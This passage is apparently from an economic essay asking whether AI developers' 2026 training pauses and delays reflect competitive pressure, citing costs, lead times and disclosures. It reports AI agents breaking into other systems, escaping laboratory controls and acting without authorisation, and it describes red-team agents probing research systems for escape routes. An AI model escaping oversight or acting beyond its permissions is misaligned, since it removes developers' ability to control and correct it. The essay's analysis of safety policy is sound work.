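| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model gains limited internet access |
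| Late September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raise concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

### How much the restraint cost

A precaution that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of how a company responds to a race. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring its advanced models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

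A company loses more from a delay when leads are short. The models at the top of Epoch AI's index stayed there for an average of 50 days, so a six-week delay is more than four fifths of the average lead. The comparison is rough because a company that starts pretraining late can make up some of the time by shortening later stages, including testing.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's delay deserves less credit than it received. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, and they can't check when the new training starts or judge whether the security work is finished. Anthropic also kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for slower progress, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. It postponed training that would bring in revenue only later, and the general release of some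 newer models.

The blog accepts that the delay was probably real. Anthropic had already disclosed it as a business risk in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. Investors don't seem to have minded. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is hard to interpret.

An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back further. According to the same post, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos, one of its most advanced models, from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If his account is right, Anthropic was restraining itself for at least part of the time before the summer's break-ins became public.

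### Did restraint follow accidents?

Three of the five steps in the table came soon after a break-in or an escape from controls. The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra came during a pause caused by an incident, though the concern was about what the model might do. Only Anthropic's November delay was not linked to a particular incident, and it came at the end of a year with many. The Mythos delay is the clearest exception to this pattern.

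The simplest leapfrogging models can't produce this pattern, because their firms respond only to how far ahead or behind they are. The worked comparison of safety testing allows for it more easily, because a firm can learn from an accident that its products are more dangerous than it thought. If the firm that tests for 17 days raises its estimate of the risk of an untested product from 10 to 20 percent, it will test for 40 days instead.

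A firm racing for one prize may respond too, but not if it believes the race is almost over. The firm in the comparison that skipped testing to win $100 billion would start testing only if it thought an untested product had more than a 50 percent chance of causing an accident. So the 2026 pauses are some evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't think they were near the end of a decisive race, or that they expected an accident to make them lose the prize as well.

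Rivals that share a company's technology can also learn from its accidents, as in Choi and colleagues' model. AI developers build their agents in similar ways, and several turned out to have had similar problems. Anthropic announced its three break-ins nine days after OpenAI announced its own. It isn't clear that the first disclosure led to the second, but Anthropic's pause is easier to explain if companies learned from one another's accidents as well as their own.

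A company with no competitors would also pause training after a break-in to fix a laboratory that its own agents could get out of, so the pause alone doesn't show how rivalry affects safety. The restart date would be more informative if outsiders knew when a company without rivals would have restarted. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found before resuming training. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had repaired all of those that affected its products' safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the repairs.

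The accidents could have reduced the companies' future profits, and in Klein and Leffler's model the threat of such a loss keeps a seller honest. There is little sign of such a loss at Anthropic. Less than four months after it disclosed the break-ins, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial sale of shares on record. Its managers may have feared a loss of customers that never came, or they may have acted for other reasons, such as concern about the public or about new laws.

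### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

Rivals who expect to meet again can both hold back, provided each can respond if the other doesn't. Some events in 2026 fit this pattern. When Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same commitment. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed joining rival developers in a voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, although agreement might be hard to reach. In late November he argued that companies needed shared safety standards and knew too little about one another's practices.

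Evaluators could supply some of that knowledge. Mowshowitz reports that they haven't received all the access the companies promised, because developers also want to protect their trade secrets.

Amodei's November essay is an unusually direct clue to how much rivalry affects precaution. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow how quickly AI improves its successors. But Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

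If that explanation is right, then in a race Anthropic waits less than a quarter as long as Amodei thinks all developers should. That would be corner-cutting in the strict sense, even though a 14-day wait is more than the company did before. It would also be chronic, because the rule applies to every such model. This fits the theory of continuing races, where a firm loses less by holding back if its rivals slow down too.

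There are other explanations. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it, so the company may be starting small. People who propose legislation may ask for more than they expect to get. The figure for all developers also isn't quite the figure Anthropic would choose if it had no rivals, since a law would have to restrain companies that Amodei trusts less than his own.

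### Other things that changed

The models became more capable over the same period, which makes both the haste of 2025 and the restraint of 2026 hard to interpret. A model that can break into other companies' systems needs more precaution than one that can't. If developers doubled their safety work while the danger tripled, the record would look like progress even though the shortfall had grown. Bengio and colleagues also found that tests before release have become less reliable, so the same number of days of testing may now reveal less.

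AI also speeds up its own development. UNN cites a METR study from November that found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that pace, a six-week delay would give up almost as much progress as a 12-week delay without that help. A developer that kept its testing time constant would give up more progress each year, which a count of days wouldn't show.

A shortage of computing power also makes the pauses harder to interpret. When Altman discussed slowing down in September, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training may cost a company less when it can use the chips to serve paying customers. Siddiqui mentions both the safety fears and the shortage, but the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

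Disclosure also changed. Google's three break-ins happened in May, but the company reported them only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the apparent cluster of accidents in 2026 is therefore due to companies looking harder and journalists asking more questions. Pauses may have become more visible too, because a developer that delayed a model in 2024 had less reason to announce it than one that is preparing a prospectus or asking Congress for new laws.

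Nobody knows how close these events are to the end of a race, or whether the race will end. Amodei describes the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successor. On that view, developers slowed down just when the theory of a last sprint predicts they would speed up. But if the decisive stage is several years away, the pauses of 2026 came in the middle of the race, where that theory predicts no sprint.
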